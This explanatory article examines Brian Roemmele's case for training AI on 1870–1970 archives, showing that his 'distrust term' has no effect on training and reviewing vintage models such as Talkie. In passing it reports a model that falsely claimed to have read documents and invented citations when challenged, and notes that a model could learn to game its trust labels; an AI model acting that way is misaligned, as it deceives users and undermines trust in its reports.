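# Brian Roemmele's case for training AI on pre-internet archives

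## What does Roemmele argue, and what has he shown?

Brian Roemmele is a technology commentator who writes on the social network X and on his membership site, Read Multiplex. In November 2025 he published a series of posts arguing that AI companies train their models on the wrong text. He says models pick up conformity and shallow thinking from Wikipedia, Reddit and the prose of modern institutions. He would instead train them on books, newspapers, patents and laboratory notebooks, mostly from 1870 to 1970. He calls this "high-protein" data, by which he means text rich in first-hand knowledge, much of it never put online.

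The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *ChatGPT and the Dawn of Computerized Hyper-Intelligence* (2023) describes Roemmele as a scientist, researcher, analyst and entrepreneur, and Future Commerce's *AI Should Empower Your Workforce, Not Replace Them* describes him as founder and president of a company called Multiplex. He described himself more modestly on The James Altucher Show's *The AI Horizon* (2023), where he recalled selling card-payment accounts to shops in the late 1990s, some of them for Elon Musk's payments firm X.com. He said he now advises large companies, writes prompts, and builds AI models in what he calls his garage lab.

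### How text shapes a model

A language model learns from a corpus, the collection of text its makers assemble for it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of tokens, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Averaged over a corpus of N tokens, the penalty is

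$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t. This number is the loss. A model that gave the right token a 90% chance incurs about 0.1 at that position; one that gave it 1% incurs about 4.6. After each batch of text the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the loss falls slightly.

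That formula has no term for truth, so a line from a forged memoir counts the same as a line from a laboratory notebook. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a source that supplies a tenth of the tokens has a tenth of the weight. Roemmele is right about both points, and they account for most of his proposal's appeal.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues documents. To get an assistant that answers some questions and declines others, companies add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Often they also have people or other models score the answers, and train the model to produce more of what scores well. Much of this later work aims to improve alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches the intentions and values it is meant to follow. Whose values those are is a separate question, and it is important to Roemmele's argument.

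### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as possible, his case runs like this:

1. A model takes its facts from its corpus, and along with them its tone and its standards for what counts as true.
2. Modern corpora give Wikipedia, Reddit and institutional prose more weight than such text deserves.
3. People who write in those places do well by agreeing. Wikipedia editors must cite what someone has already published, Reddit voters lift the comments they like, and an institution's spokespeople keep to its line. A model that learns to predict this text learns to defer.
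4. The people who wrote notebooks, patents and technical books between 1870 and 1970 stood closer to the work they described, and nobody can quietly revise their pages now.
5. So a model trained mainly on their writing would be wiser, more open to new ideas and better aligned.

The first step in Roemmele's argument needs only one qualification. A model learns to predict what comes next from what came before, so it doesn't blend its sources into a single average voice. A model trained on both forum threads and notebooks can continue either, depending on how the text it is given begins. The mix of sources mostly affects how it writes by default.

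The second is hard to check for current models, since few leading companies publish their training mixes. OpenAI did publish the mix for GPT-3 in 2020, and it gives Roemmele some support. Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI collected but 3% of the training mix, because OpenAI chose to sample it more heavily. Web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted went from roughly 4% of the collection to 22% of the mix. Books stayed near their natural share, at 13% of the collection and 16% of the mix. However, the Reddit-based set was made up of outside pages selected by users' votes, so OpenAI was not giving extra weight to Reddit's own discussions.

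Step 4 looks like the weakest part of the argument. It conflates being first-hand with being fixed, and neither guarantees that a page is right. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter, working from his own microscope slides, reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated the figure until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better preparations and counted 46. Painter's paper is first-hand, and nobody has tampered with it. A corpus that stops in the middle of the twentieth century would contain three decades of people deferring to it, so excluding the internet does not exclude conformity.

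Roemmele's conclusion combines two claims. The first is that a great deal of practical knowledge sits in documents that nobody has scanned, so no existing model can have learned it. This is very plausible, and it would justify digitising old archives even if everything else he says were wrong. The second is that training on old text makes a model reason better. This is an empirical hypothesis, and it doesn't follow from steps 1 to 4 without some evidence that the character of the training text affects a model's judgement and that the effect survives fine-tuning.

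### From the "wisdom keeper" to the archive

In 2023 Roemmele was making a different argument. According to the unofficial transcript in Petersonsphere's *ChatGPT*, he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson about a "wisdom keeper", an AI that takes in every book you read, every film you see and everything you hear over your lifetime, and that your family could still talk to after your death. The show notes to Infinite Loops' *The Wisdom Keeper* (2023), an interview from that June, list the decline of wisdom, the tragedy of lost knowledge and the need for AI that runs on your own computer. By August he had a project, SaveWisdom.org. He explained on The James Altucher Show that you buy a voice recorder for twenty or thirty dollars, answer about a thousand questions aloud (he had written some 800), convert the speech to text and build a model from it on your own computer. He insisted that the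 recordings stay off the internet. The newsletter This Week in Voice's *Sweet dreams 'til sunbeams find you* took the same message from the Peterson conversation, that people need private, local AI as a defence against the global, public kind.

In these interviews, Roemmele treats old books and pictures as things to rescue. He told Altucher that much of the internet disappears even as people build it. He had been posting photographs of forgotten machines, including a two-wheeled car from the 1930s that a gyroscope kept upright, and strangers insisted that an AI had made the picture. He said that if nobody kept showing people such things, AI would persuade them that none of it had happened. He also complained that today's cars all look alike, whereas early car makers had tried everything, and that people want a higher authority to tell them what truth is. Most of the ideas in his 2025 argument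 are already present here, namely the fixed record, the inventive past and the suspicion of official truth. He had not yet combined them into a method for training AI, and he never proposed a model built on text from 1870 to 1970 in the Altucher conversation.

In 2023 he also blamed a different stage of training. He objected to the rules that companies add afterwards, and his remedy was a cleverly written prompt. One of his "super prompts", which he described to Future Commerce, has ChatGPT play a Yale professor who moderates a 35-round debate between two opponents. The professor must identify every logical fallacy, and whoever committed it must admit it. Another, which he described to Altucher, makes the AI the only psychologist aboard a ship to Mars, so that it cannot tell the user to see somebody else. He was delighted with the results, and described the user as having the corpus of human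 knowledge as a guide.

But this corpus, as he told Peterson, came mostly from the internet. (He put it at a couple of billion words, which is far too low, since GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens.) If a page of instructions could get fierce, well-argued dissent out of such a model, then the model was already capable of it, and its default behaviour needed fixing. Roemmele could reasonably reply that no prompt can retrieve a notebook the model never read, but that supports only his claim about coverage, not his claim about character.

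Two other remarks Roemmele made in 2023 are hard to reconcile with his later position. He told Future Commerce that a system cannot learn what is good unless its training includes the bad as a reference point, which is a reason to keep Reddit in the training data. He told Altucher that truth is an observation made with the best tools available, so it changes when someone invents a microscope. On that view, material from the decades after 1970 should count for more because instruments were better.

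Roemmele developed his 2025 argument over nine days in November. On the 21st he cited a new preprint as evidence that modern training text does harm. On the 25th he published a formula, the distrust term, that would change the training loss so that a model favours old primary sources over modern official ones, and on the 29th he discussed ethics.

Roemmele's cutoff is 1970 for notebooks, 1980 for patents, 1995 for claims he regards as "coordinated", and 1957 for ethics. His point that paper cannot be edited does not explain any of these years, since a notebook from 1985 is as fixed as one from 1965. The 1995 date does coincide with the web reaching the general public. Ayn Rand published *Atlas Shrugged* in 1957, and its moral outlook is very close to the one Roemmele wants for AI, but the connection is only a guess.

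### Aligned to what?

In the post of 29 November, Roemmele asks for models that uphold individual rights and rational self-interest, and he rejects utilitarian reasoning. Utilitarians judge an act by its total effect on everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. The standard objection is that this can justify something monstrous, such as killing one healthy patient to give five others the organs. Believers in individual rights hold that there are things you may not do to a person, even to increase total welfare. Many philosophers agree, but far fewer would add rational self-interest as a guiding principle. Kantians and most religious moralists also reject utilitarianism, yet they think morality often requires us to set our own interest aside.

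When Roemmele says that a model would be better aligned, he means aligned to one contested ethic. He can argue for that ethic, but his corpus doesn't supply it. Henry Sidgwick published *The Methods of Ethics*, perhaps the most careful defence of utilitarianism ever written, in 1874. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had labelled feeble-minded, and respectable opinion largely accepted it. Text from 1870 to 1970 includes the views of individualists, eugenicists, Stalinists, missionaries and trade unionists. Someone would have to choose among them, by selecting documents or by fine-tuning afterwards, which is what Roemmele objected to when OpenAI's staff did it.

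His views on this have also changed. In 2023 he told Altucher that building in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would do more for safety than any amount of fine-tuning. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. That is an extremely demanding duty to strangers, and it is hard to see how it fits with self-interest.

### The preprint

The paper Roemmele cited on 21 November had appeared the day before on Zenodo, an open repository where researchers post their own work. In *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), an independent researcher examines one extended dialogue with one commercial model, called only "Model Z". The researcher reports that the model falsely claimed to have read scientific documents and invented page numbers, sections and identifiers for them. When challenged, it apologised, said it had now read the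 document, and made up something new. The researcher calls this pattern the False-Correction Loop. The researcher also reports that the model was more sceptical of unconventional research than of institutional sources, and proposes an eight-stage "Novel Hypothesis Suppression Pipeline" to explain this difference.

The behaviour itself is quite believable. Peterson had described something similar to Roemmele in 2023. He estimated that 10 to 15% of the references ChatGPT gave him did not exist, and said it would apologise when he pointed this out, though in his case it then produced the correct reference. Roemmele answered that he had seen invented web addresses, and invented studies credited to real scientists. He thought these errors were interesting and deserved more research, but he did not blame Wikipedia for them.

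The preprint cannot support the use Roemmele makes of it. The study is "output-only", meaning that the researcher saw what the model wrote but not its weights or training text. Many different internal processes could produce the same transcript, so an eight-stage mechanism is a conjecture. Repetition within a single conversation also doesn't show that an effect is reproducible. Once the model has falsely claimed to have read something, it predicts its next words from a text that includes that claim, so further false claims are to be expected. To show reproducibility, the researcher would have needed many fresh conversations, preferably with several models.

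*Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* attributes the behaviour to the combination of a reward hierarchy that favours coherence and engagement over accuracy and a bias towards authority in the training data. Such rewards are applied in the later stages of training, so if they are at fault, a company could replace its whole corpus with Victorian engineering manuals and still get the loop. Changing the corpus might not prevent invented citations either. A model trained to continue journal articles from 1912 would have learned what a reference from 1912 looks like, and could fake one just as easily.

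Only the finding about unequal scepticism is relevant to Roemmele's thesis, and one dialogue doesn't settle whether that scepticism is a fault. It is usually sensible to trust a lone researcher's unconventional claim less than an established result. The preprint doesn't describe the experiment needed to show bias, in which claims already known to be true or false are presented many times with only the attached name and institution changed. It also doesn't describe repeating that experiment on models that differ only in their training data, which would be needed to show that the data caused the bias.

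### The archives

Roemmele says that he has spent years collecting books, newspapers, microfiche and notebooks, and that he trains private models. On The James Altucher Show he gestured at the shelves of books behind him, most of them by dead authors, and said he likes to buy used copies to read their former owners' notes. There is no reason to doubt that he has a large collection of old material, but it is unclear how large it is, which years it covers, and how much of it he has turned into machine-readable text. A search found no inventory listing the collection's sizes and dates, and no corpus, model weights or test results that he had released by December 2026.

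Outsiders can read the formula, the posts and the prompts, about 300 of which he said he had already published by 2023. In interviews, he also reports results. He says that one member of his site, who had been in analysis for 27 years, had a breakthrough after six hours with the Mars prompt, and that employees who learn to use AI become seven times more powerful. He gives no measurement for the second claim. Both claims concern AI in general or models trained on the internet, so even if they are accurate, they are not evidence about training on old text.

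Some of this secrecy comes with the kind of AI he favours. He wants a person's model to live on that person's computer, where he has no access to it, and a company's model to run on machines cut off from the internet, so it would be unreasonable to expect him to publish those. But he could release a catalogue and some sample pages from his archive of old newspapers without revealing anything private. US copyright has expired on works published before 1931, which covers well over half of his preferred century. He could usefully add two small models of the same design, one trained on his material and the other on an equal number of modern tokens, along with their answers to the same questions.

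## Would his training formula make a model trust old sources?

Roemmele's formula would not make a model trust old sources, at least not in the form he published. Adding his 25 November distrust term to the training loss increases the loss value but produces the same model. The formula has a simple fix, and developers have used versions of it for years.

### The formula

For each piece of text, the distrust term is

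$$L_{\text{distrust}} = \alpha\,\bigl(\ln(1-w)+H\bigr)^2$$

The authority weight, w, runs from 0 to 0.99 and scores how official or widely cited a source is. Roemmele puts modern institutional text near 0.99 and old primary sources at about 0.3 or below. The provenance entropy, H, scores, in bits, how many separate, uneditable origins a claim has. He gives modern official text 0 and old offline material 5.5 or more. The constant α scales the whole term. The *Complete Training Guide* documents an independent programmer's attempt to use the formula. It reproduces Roemmele's code with α set to 2.7 and a comment that "truth is the heaviest term".

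Roemmele claims that the term gives sources from 1870 to 1970 a "reward multiplier" of more than 30. Readers can check this against the last column below, which applies the published formula to each pair of labels and contains no measurements from a model.

| Text | Whose labels | w | H | ln(1 − w) + H | Term at α = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern official text | Roemmele | 0.99 | 0 | −4.61 | 57.3 |
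| Old primary source | Roemmele | 0.30 | 5.5 | 5.14 | 71.4 |
| Wikipedia | *Complete Training Guide* | 0.90 | 1.0 | −1.30 | 4.6 |
| Patent from 1923 | *Complete Training Guide* | 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.45 | 149.8 |
| News summaries | *Complete Training Guide* | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

With Roemmele's typical values, the term is 21.2α for the modern text and 26.5α for the old, a ratio of 1.25. Changing α doesn't affect this ratio because α cancels.

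The guide does reach a ratio of about 32, by comparing the patent with Wikipedia. For Wikipedia, the logarithm is −2.3 and the entropy is +1, so they partly cancel before the squaring. This makes Wikipedia's score small, so the patent's looks enormous by comparison. For news summaries, the two terms happen to cancel almost completely. If a higher score meant more trust, a model ought to trust Wikipedia about 130 times as much as a news summary, which can't be what anyone intended.

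The underlying problem is that squaring removes the sign. The term is zero wherever H equals −ln(1 − w), for example at w = 0.9 and H = 2.3, and it grows on both sides of that point. With H held at 2.3, a source with no authority (w = 0) and a source with the maximum authority (w = 0.99) both score 5.3α.

Roemmele also mixes logarithm bases, taking a natural logarithm of w but measuring H in bits, which use base 2. With both in the same base, his typical old source loses its 25% advantage and scores only 0.56 times as much as his typical modern one. Raising the ceiling on w from 0.99 to 0.995 also makes the modern source score higher, so the formula's preference for old text is weak.

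### How many origins does a notebook have?

Shannon entropy, the measure Roemmele borrows for H, describes how evenly something is spread over a set of possibilities. If a claim has several origins, and a share $p_i$ of the evidence comes from origin i, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The documents Roemmele most wants to rescue, those that exist in a single copy in somebody's attic, do worst under his own definition. A claim that traces back to one notebook has a single origin with a share of 1, so its entropy is 0, the same score he gives modern official text. A unique notebook with w = 0.3 therefore gets a distrust term of 0.13α, against 21.2α for the official text.

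To get a high score, a claim needs many origins in equal shares. If the evidence is sorted into six kinds (notebooks, patents, letters, newspapers, court records and instrument readings), the maximum score is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Reaching 5.5 bits takes about 45 equally weighted origins. The 7.5 bits that the guide gives to one patent would take 181, and the 8.1 bits it gives to one laboratory notebook from 1950 would take 274.

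A result that many people reached separately is usually better evidence than one person's result, and a score for that could be useful. But the formula only counts origins. Small-town papers in 1910 filled their columns with wire copy and reprints, so 45 newspapers may carry one reporter's mistake. A modern measurement that 45 laboratories repeated also deserves 5.5 bits as much as anything from 1920. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to trace each claim in each document to its sources. The programmer behind the guide instead assigns one typical value to each dataset, so all patents start from 7.0 bits.

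### Why adding the term changes nothing

Even a perfect trustworthiness score would fail if a developer used it as Roemmele proposes, because of how training uses the loss.

Before adjusting the model's internal numbers, the training program calculates for each one how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, which the program uses to determine which way to move each number. The step depends only on the slopes, not on how high the loss is.

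Write θ for all the model's internal numbers. The ordinary prediction loss depends on θ, because a change to the model changes its predictions. The distrust term doesn't. Somebody wrote down w and H for each document before training began, and nothing the model learns can alter a label in a spreadsheet. So its slope is zero everywhere:

$$\nabla_\theta\bigl(L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta)+L_{\text{distrust}}\bigr)=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta)$$

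A driver choosing a way home faces the same situation if every road charges the same toll. The toll makes the trip more expensive but gives the driver no reason to prefer one road over another.

Calling the term a "reward multiplier" also gets the direction wrong. The term is a loss, which training lowers, whereas some other training methods use a reward and raise it. A patent that scores 150 is therefore penalized more than Wikipedia, which scores 4.6.

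Someone might try to rescue the formula by having the model estimate w and H itself as it reads. The term would then have a slope, and training could act on it. Unfortunately, the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to make the two halves cancel. For an old notebook with a high H, the model could do that by rating the notebook as more official, or by finding fewer origins for its claims. It would be learning to game the labels, in the opposite direction from the one Roemmele wants. (The ethics formula he posted on 29 November also adds a penalty based on labels, and has no effect on the gradient for the same reason.)

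### The independent implementation

A programmer using the GitHub account arosboro built software around the formula. Ecosyste.ms' *your_ai* (2025), a directory entry for the project, dates the repository to 28 November, three days after Roemmele's post, and the last change to 20 December. The software fine-tunes existing models on Apple computers. The project is substantial, with scripts for downloading, labelling, training and testing. It follows the published formula faithfully, adding the distrust term to the prediction loss, so it has the same problem.

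Several passages in the guide make sense only if the term responds to training. One lists a fall in the distrust loss from 1.5 to 0.5 as typical. With the guide's labels and example mix of sources, the term should average about 39 throughout training. Another passage recommends raising α to 2.9 or 3.0 if the trained model shows too little distrust. That would increase the printed total by a few points without changing the model.

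The guide also describes jumps in the loss, from around 20 to over 100 within a few steps, and attributes them partly to the size of the distrust term. Some of those jumps may only reflect which documents were in each batch. With two examples in a batch, the term would be about 5 if both came from Wikipedia and about 130 if both were patents. The guide also lists jumps in the gradient, but the term adds nothing to the gradient, so those need a different explanation, such as too large a step size.

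The choice of text can change the model. The scripts are set to build a training set with 25–30% old primary sources, 25–35% academic material and 35–40% modern official text. If old sources fall below a quarter, the software keeps all of them and discards some of the rest. A model fine-tuned on that mix could well write differently afterwards. But the guide includes the modern official text as a contrast, on the assumption that the distrust term will teach the model to discount it. Because the term does nothing, the model learns to predict that text, which is the largest share of the mix.

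The labels also have problems. The scoring script lowers a text's authority if it predates 1970 or contains signs of first-hand work, such as a patent or an experiment. Phrases like "experts agree" raise it. This is closer to scoring a document's age and style than to tracing where its claims came from. The guide lists its patents as dating from before 1970, but its download script uses BigPatent, a dataset of US patents filed after 1971.

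A search found no measurements from a model trained this way. The guide includes sample scores and a message that the model has been validated, but these appear under headings that read "Expected Output" and only illustrate what a successful run might look like. The project's automated tests check that the code computes the formula correctly, but a correctly computed term could still have no effect.

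A proper test would be easy to run. The software has a setting for the strength of the distrust term, so a user could train one model with the setting at 1 and another with it at 0, using the same documents in the same order. The two models should match, apart from tiny rounding differences. Changing the share of old text and training again would show how the mix affects the model.

### Multiply, don't add

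The repair is to multiply each document's prediction loss by a weight:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss on document i and $v_i$ is the weight the developer gives that document. The weight now multiplies a loss that depends on θ, so it changes the gradient. A document with a weight of 30 contributes thirty times as much to the gradient as it would with a weight of 1. Sampling that document thirty times as often has the same effect on average and is usually easier.

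This would give Roemmele a real multiplier. If old sources make up 1% of a corpus, a weight of 30 raises their effective share to about 23%. The ratio of 1.25 from his typical values would raise it to only 1.25%, a barely noticeable change. He would do better to drop the squared formula and choose the weights by hand, since it would give a lone notebook almost no weight and could erase a source entirely where the two halves cancel.

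Thirty is also a lot of repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes helped less and less. So a developer can't keep making up for an archive's small size by weighting it more heavily.

### What developers already do

Developers already give some training text more weight than other text, so Roemmele is wrong to present the mechanism behind his term as something current training lacks. OpenAI sampled Wikipedia more heavily for GPT-3. In fine-tuning, developers commonly give the user's side of a conversation a weight of zero, so the model learns only from the replies.

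The practice has since become much more elaborate. On 20 November 2025, five days before Roemmele's post, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of models with a public training recipe. Its researchers sorted web pages by topic and estimated quality. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics to find a good balance, then repeated the highest-scoring pages several times and left out the lowest-scoring ones. They also added a large collection of academic papers converted from PDF files. Anyone who wanted to favour old patents could use the same methods with a score that ranks those patents higher.

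His claim about which sources developers have favoured has better support. For the first Llama model in 2023, Meta's researchers trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites, and discarded web pages that didn't resemble them. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and colleagues built a quality filter and kept roughly the top tenth of the pages it scored. Their examples of good text came from a set of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. So Wikipedia's and Reddit's standards did determine what text some models were trained on, even when that text came from elsewhere. These filters mostly select for clear, informative writing, and neither was designed to measure how many separate observers supported a claim.

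Tools for tracing a document's influence on a finished model have a similar limitation. They estimate how the model would have turned out without that document, and typically give a high score to any document that improved the model's predictions, regardless of who wrote it. Even a deliberately poisoned document can score well if it lowers the loss.

### Weighting is still not trust

Giving old text more weight makes a model better at predicting old text, which is different from trusting it. Trust shows in which source the model favors when, for example, a notebook and a health agency disagree. To learn to favor one type of source, a model needs information about where each passage came from. The arosboro project mostly leaves this out of training, because its software stores the labels and dataset name beside each passage but trains the model only on the passage.

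It is easy to add a document's source to its training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted it for the rest. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters matched a standard model trained on about 50% more text. Users could also steer it by starting a prompt with a suitable address. A developer could use a label such as "laboratory notebook, 1923" in the same way.

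Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested trust more directly in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2023). They fine-tuned models on made-up definitions, each marked with one of two meaningless tags, along with questions and answers. The answers agreed with the definitions under one tag but not with those under the other. They then showed the models new definitions with the same tags but no questions. The models more readily absorbed the definitions with the tag that had matched the answers, and used them more in later answers.

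This is roughly the behaviour Roemmele wants, and it came from evidence about which source had been right, without a special term in the loss. To reproduce it with notebooks and official reports, he would need many questions with known answers, including some where the notebook was wrong, as Painter was about the 48 chromosomes.

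## How much usable old text is there, and what do models trained on it do?

Before a developer can favour old text, by weighting it or labelling its source, somebody has to make it machine-readable. Much of what is openly available comes from Harvard. In 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library, released Institutional Books, nearly one million public-domain volumes containing about 242 billion tokens. It then worked with the Boston Public Library on newspapers. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scans of pages printed between 1795 and 1930.

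These collections are small by an AI company's standards. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Harvard's books would make up 0.7% of that, and the Boston newspapers less than 0.05%.

Much more text exists on paper and film. The Boston Public Library holds tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised roughly three million, which supports Roemmele's point that models have never been trained on much of the record. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford estimate in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that they could assemble well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

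The supply of old text limits how large a model can usefully be. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens for each parameter, or adjustable number inside the model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) applies this rule to old Polish print. By the same rule, Harvard's books are enough for a model with about 12 billion parameters, and a trillion tokens are enough for one with 50 billion.

### From page image to text

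Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that converts page images into text, makes many mistakes with old print, and newspapers are especially hard. A newspaper page may have eight narrow columns, and a program that misses the gap between two of them reads straight across, joining half a line from one article to half a line from another. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that traditional OCR programs often failed to detect columns and struggled with large decorative type. The Boston Public Library reports that its old software misread a Springfield paper from December 1910, turning the surname Prevost into "a eyo" and moving part of a minister's name to the wrong line.

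To address this, the project first cut each page into pieces. A small detection model found 83.1 million articles, advertisements and notices, about 56 to a page, and a compact AI model then transcribed each one.

AI transcription creates a new problem because the model predicts plausible text as well as reading the letters. In one damaged advertisement it correctly restored the missing letters, but Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that such predictions can also cause errors. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcribers inserted modern facts into old pages. This weakens Roemmele's argument that nobody can revise the old record. The original pages don't change, but a model learns from the transcription, which can contain errors that are hard to spot.

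Bad transcription also makes training much less efficient. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computation, models trained on conventional OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70%.

Cleaning can throw away good material, though. Kocur's rules dropped longer lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. This removed about a tenth of the lines but 52% of all the digits, thinning out tables, price lists and dated entries. In a laboratory notebook, such lines would often contain the results.

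Some publications also scan better than others, so OCR can unintentionally skew a corpus. Researchers have reported a case in which results from digitised newspapers were skewed towards expensive, conservative papers. A developer who kept only the cleanest text could capture only a narrow range of the period's opinion.

### The copyright line

Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because later works were still under US copyright when they built their corpus. Copyright in published works of that era can last 95 years, so a book from 1970 may stay protected through 2065. Owners of works published before 1964 had to renew their copyright after 28 years, and most owners of books didn't. Many books from 1931 to 1963 are therefore already free to use, but somebody has to check the renewal records title by title. Renewal is automatic for works from 1964 onwards.

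Copyright also restricts some of Roemmele's favourite sources much more than others. Patent text is mostly free to copy. Copyright in an unpublished notebook usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so the notebooks of an independent chemist who died in 1970 stay protected through 2040, even if she filled them in 1925. If a chemist's notebooks belonged to her employer, the term is generally 120 years from when she wrote them.

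Copyright doesn't always prevent training. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought and train on them, but not to keep pirated copies. AI companies now buy printed books mainly because text from before 2022 is free of AI output. A paperback from 2015 serves that purpose as well as a manual from 1915, so these purchases don't show that the companies share Roemmele's view of modern writing.

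### Talkie and its modern twin

Vintage models, which are language models trained only on text published before a stated year, are the nearest thing to a test of his proposal. Levine and colleagues released one called Talkie in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, and its corpus contains 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. This corpus is close to what Roemmele asks for, except that it lacks notebooks and has an earlier cutoff.

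The team also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The twin has the same design as Talkie and, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, used the same amount of computation. The comparison is very relevant to Roemmele's argument because he blames web text.

Talkie did worse on average. Leaving out questions about things nobody in 1930 could have known roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and a different range of subjects explain the remaining gap, so the result doesn't show that old writing is worse to learn from. It also gives no sign that old writing makes a model reason better.

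In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with other vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, and with two modern models. They used ARC, which consists of school science questions split into easy and hard sets, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, hard (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
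|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | to 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie is somewhat ahead of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters, and far behind Qwen3-4B.

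Much of that gap comes from the tests' language, which is unfamiliar to Talkie. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag scenes on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had an AI model rewrite 2,048 of them in a pre-1800 setting. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66% to 54%, while Talkie's rose from 51% to 52%. Qwen3-4B still scored slightly higher on the rewritten scenes with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, although it was trained on more than a hundred times as much text.

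Levine and colleagues also tested whether Talkie could write programs in Python, which no text from 1930 could have prepared it for. They showed it some example programs and then gave it new problems. It solved only those that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The web-trained models did far better, but their corpus includes computer code. Talkie's decoder suggests some grasp of inverse operations, so old text can teach a model a little that carries over to new problems.

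### Knowledge of its own period

If training on old text has an advantage anywhere, it should be on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scores models in two ways on 866 questions written from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930.

The first test measured how much probability each model gave to the historical answer compared with several wrong ones. Talkie favoured the right answer on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions, against 34% for its modern twin. This is good evidence for Roemmele's claim about coverage, since the two models differ mainly in their training text.

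When the models then wrote their own answers, the conversational version of Talkie scored 23% on knowledge questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96%. GPT-6 Astra also came closer to the style of the requested decade. It is a far more capable system and can reason at length before answering, so this isn't a fair test of the training text. It does show that a model trained on modern text can still learn a great deal about the nineteenth century.

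### How Talkie learned to converse

Levine and colleagues fine-tuned Talkie on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged Talkie's responses to a range of prompts, and the team trained Talkie on those judgements. Claude's average rating for how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team fine-tuned Talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

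The team acknowledges that this gave Talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version wrote listicles after the training. Luo and colleagues tested models on historical events from before each model's cutoff, requiring both the correct year and some correct information beyond the question. Talkie's success rate rose from 2.9% before the conversational training to 34.5% after it. The model presumably had most of the knowledge already, but further training, partly guided by a model that had learned from the web, made it accessible.

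Luo and colleagues kept modern language out of TypewriterLM's fine-tuning answers by limiting each one to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The model recalled 6.2% of events at best. It is smaller than Talkie and learned from about a fifth as much text, so the stricter method may not explain the low recall.

### Ranke-4B, TimeCapsuleLLM and others

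Ranke-4B, built by economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and neither can a modern model, however carefully someone writes the prompt. A model trained only on earlier text avoids this problem. The paper says that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth want to use them to study how people reasoned when they didn't know what would happen next, which is a different aim from giving good advice today.

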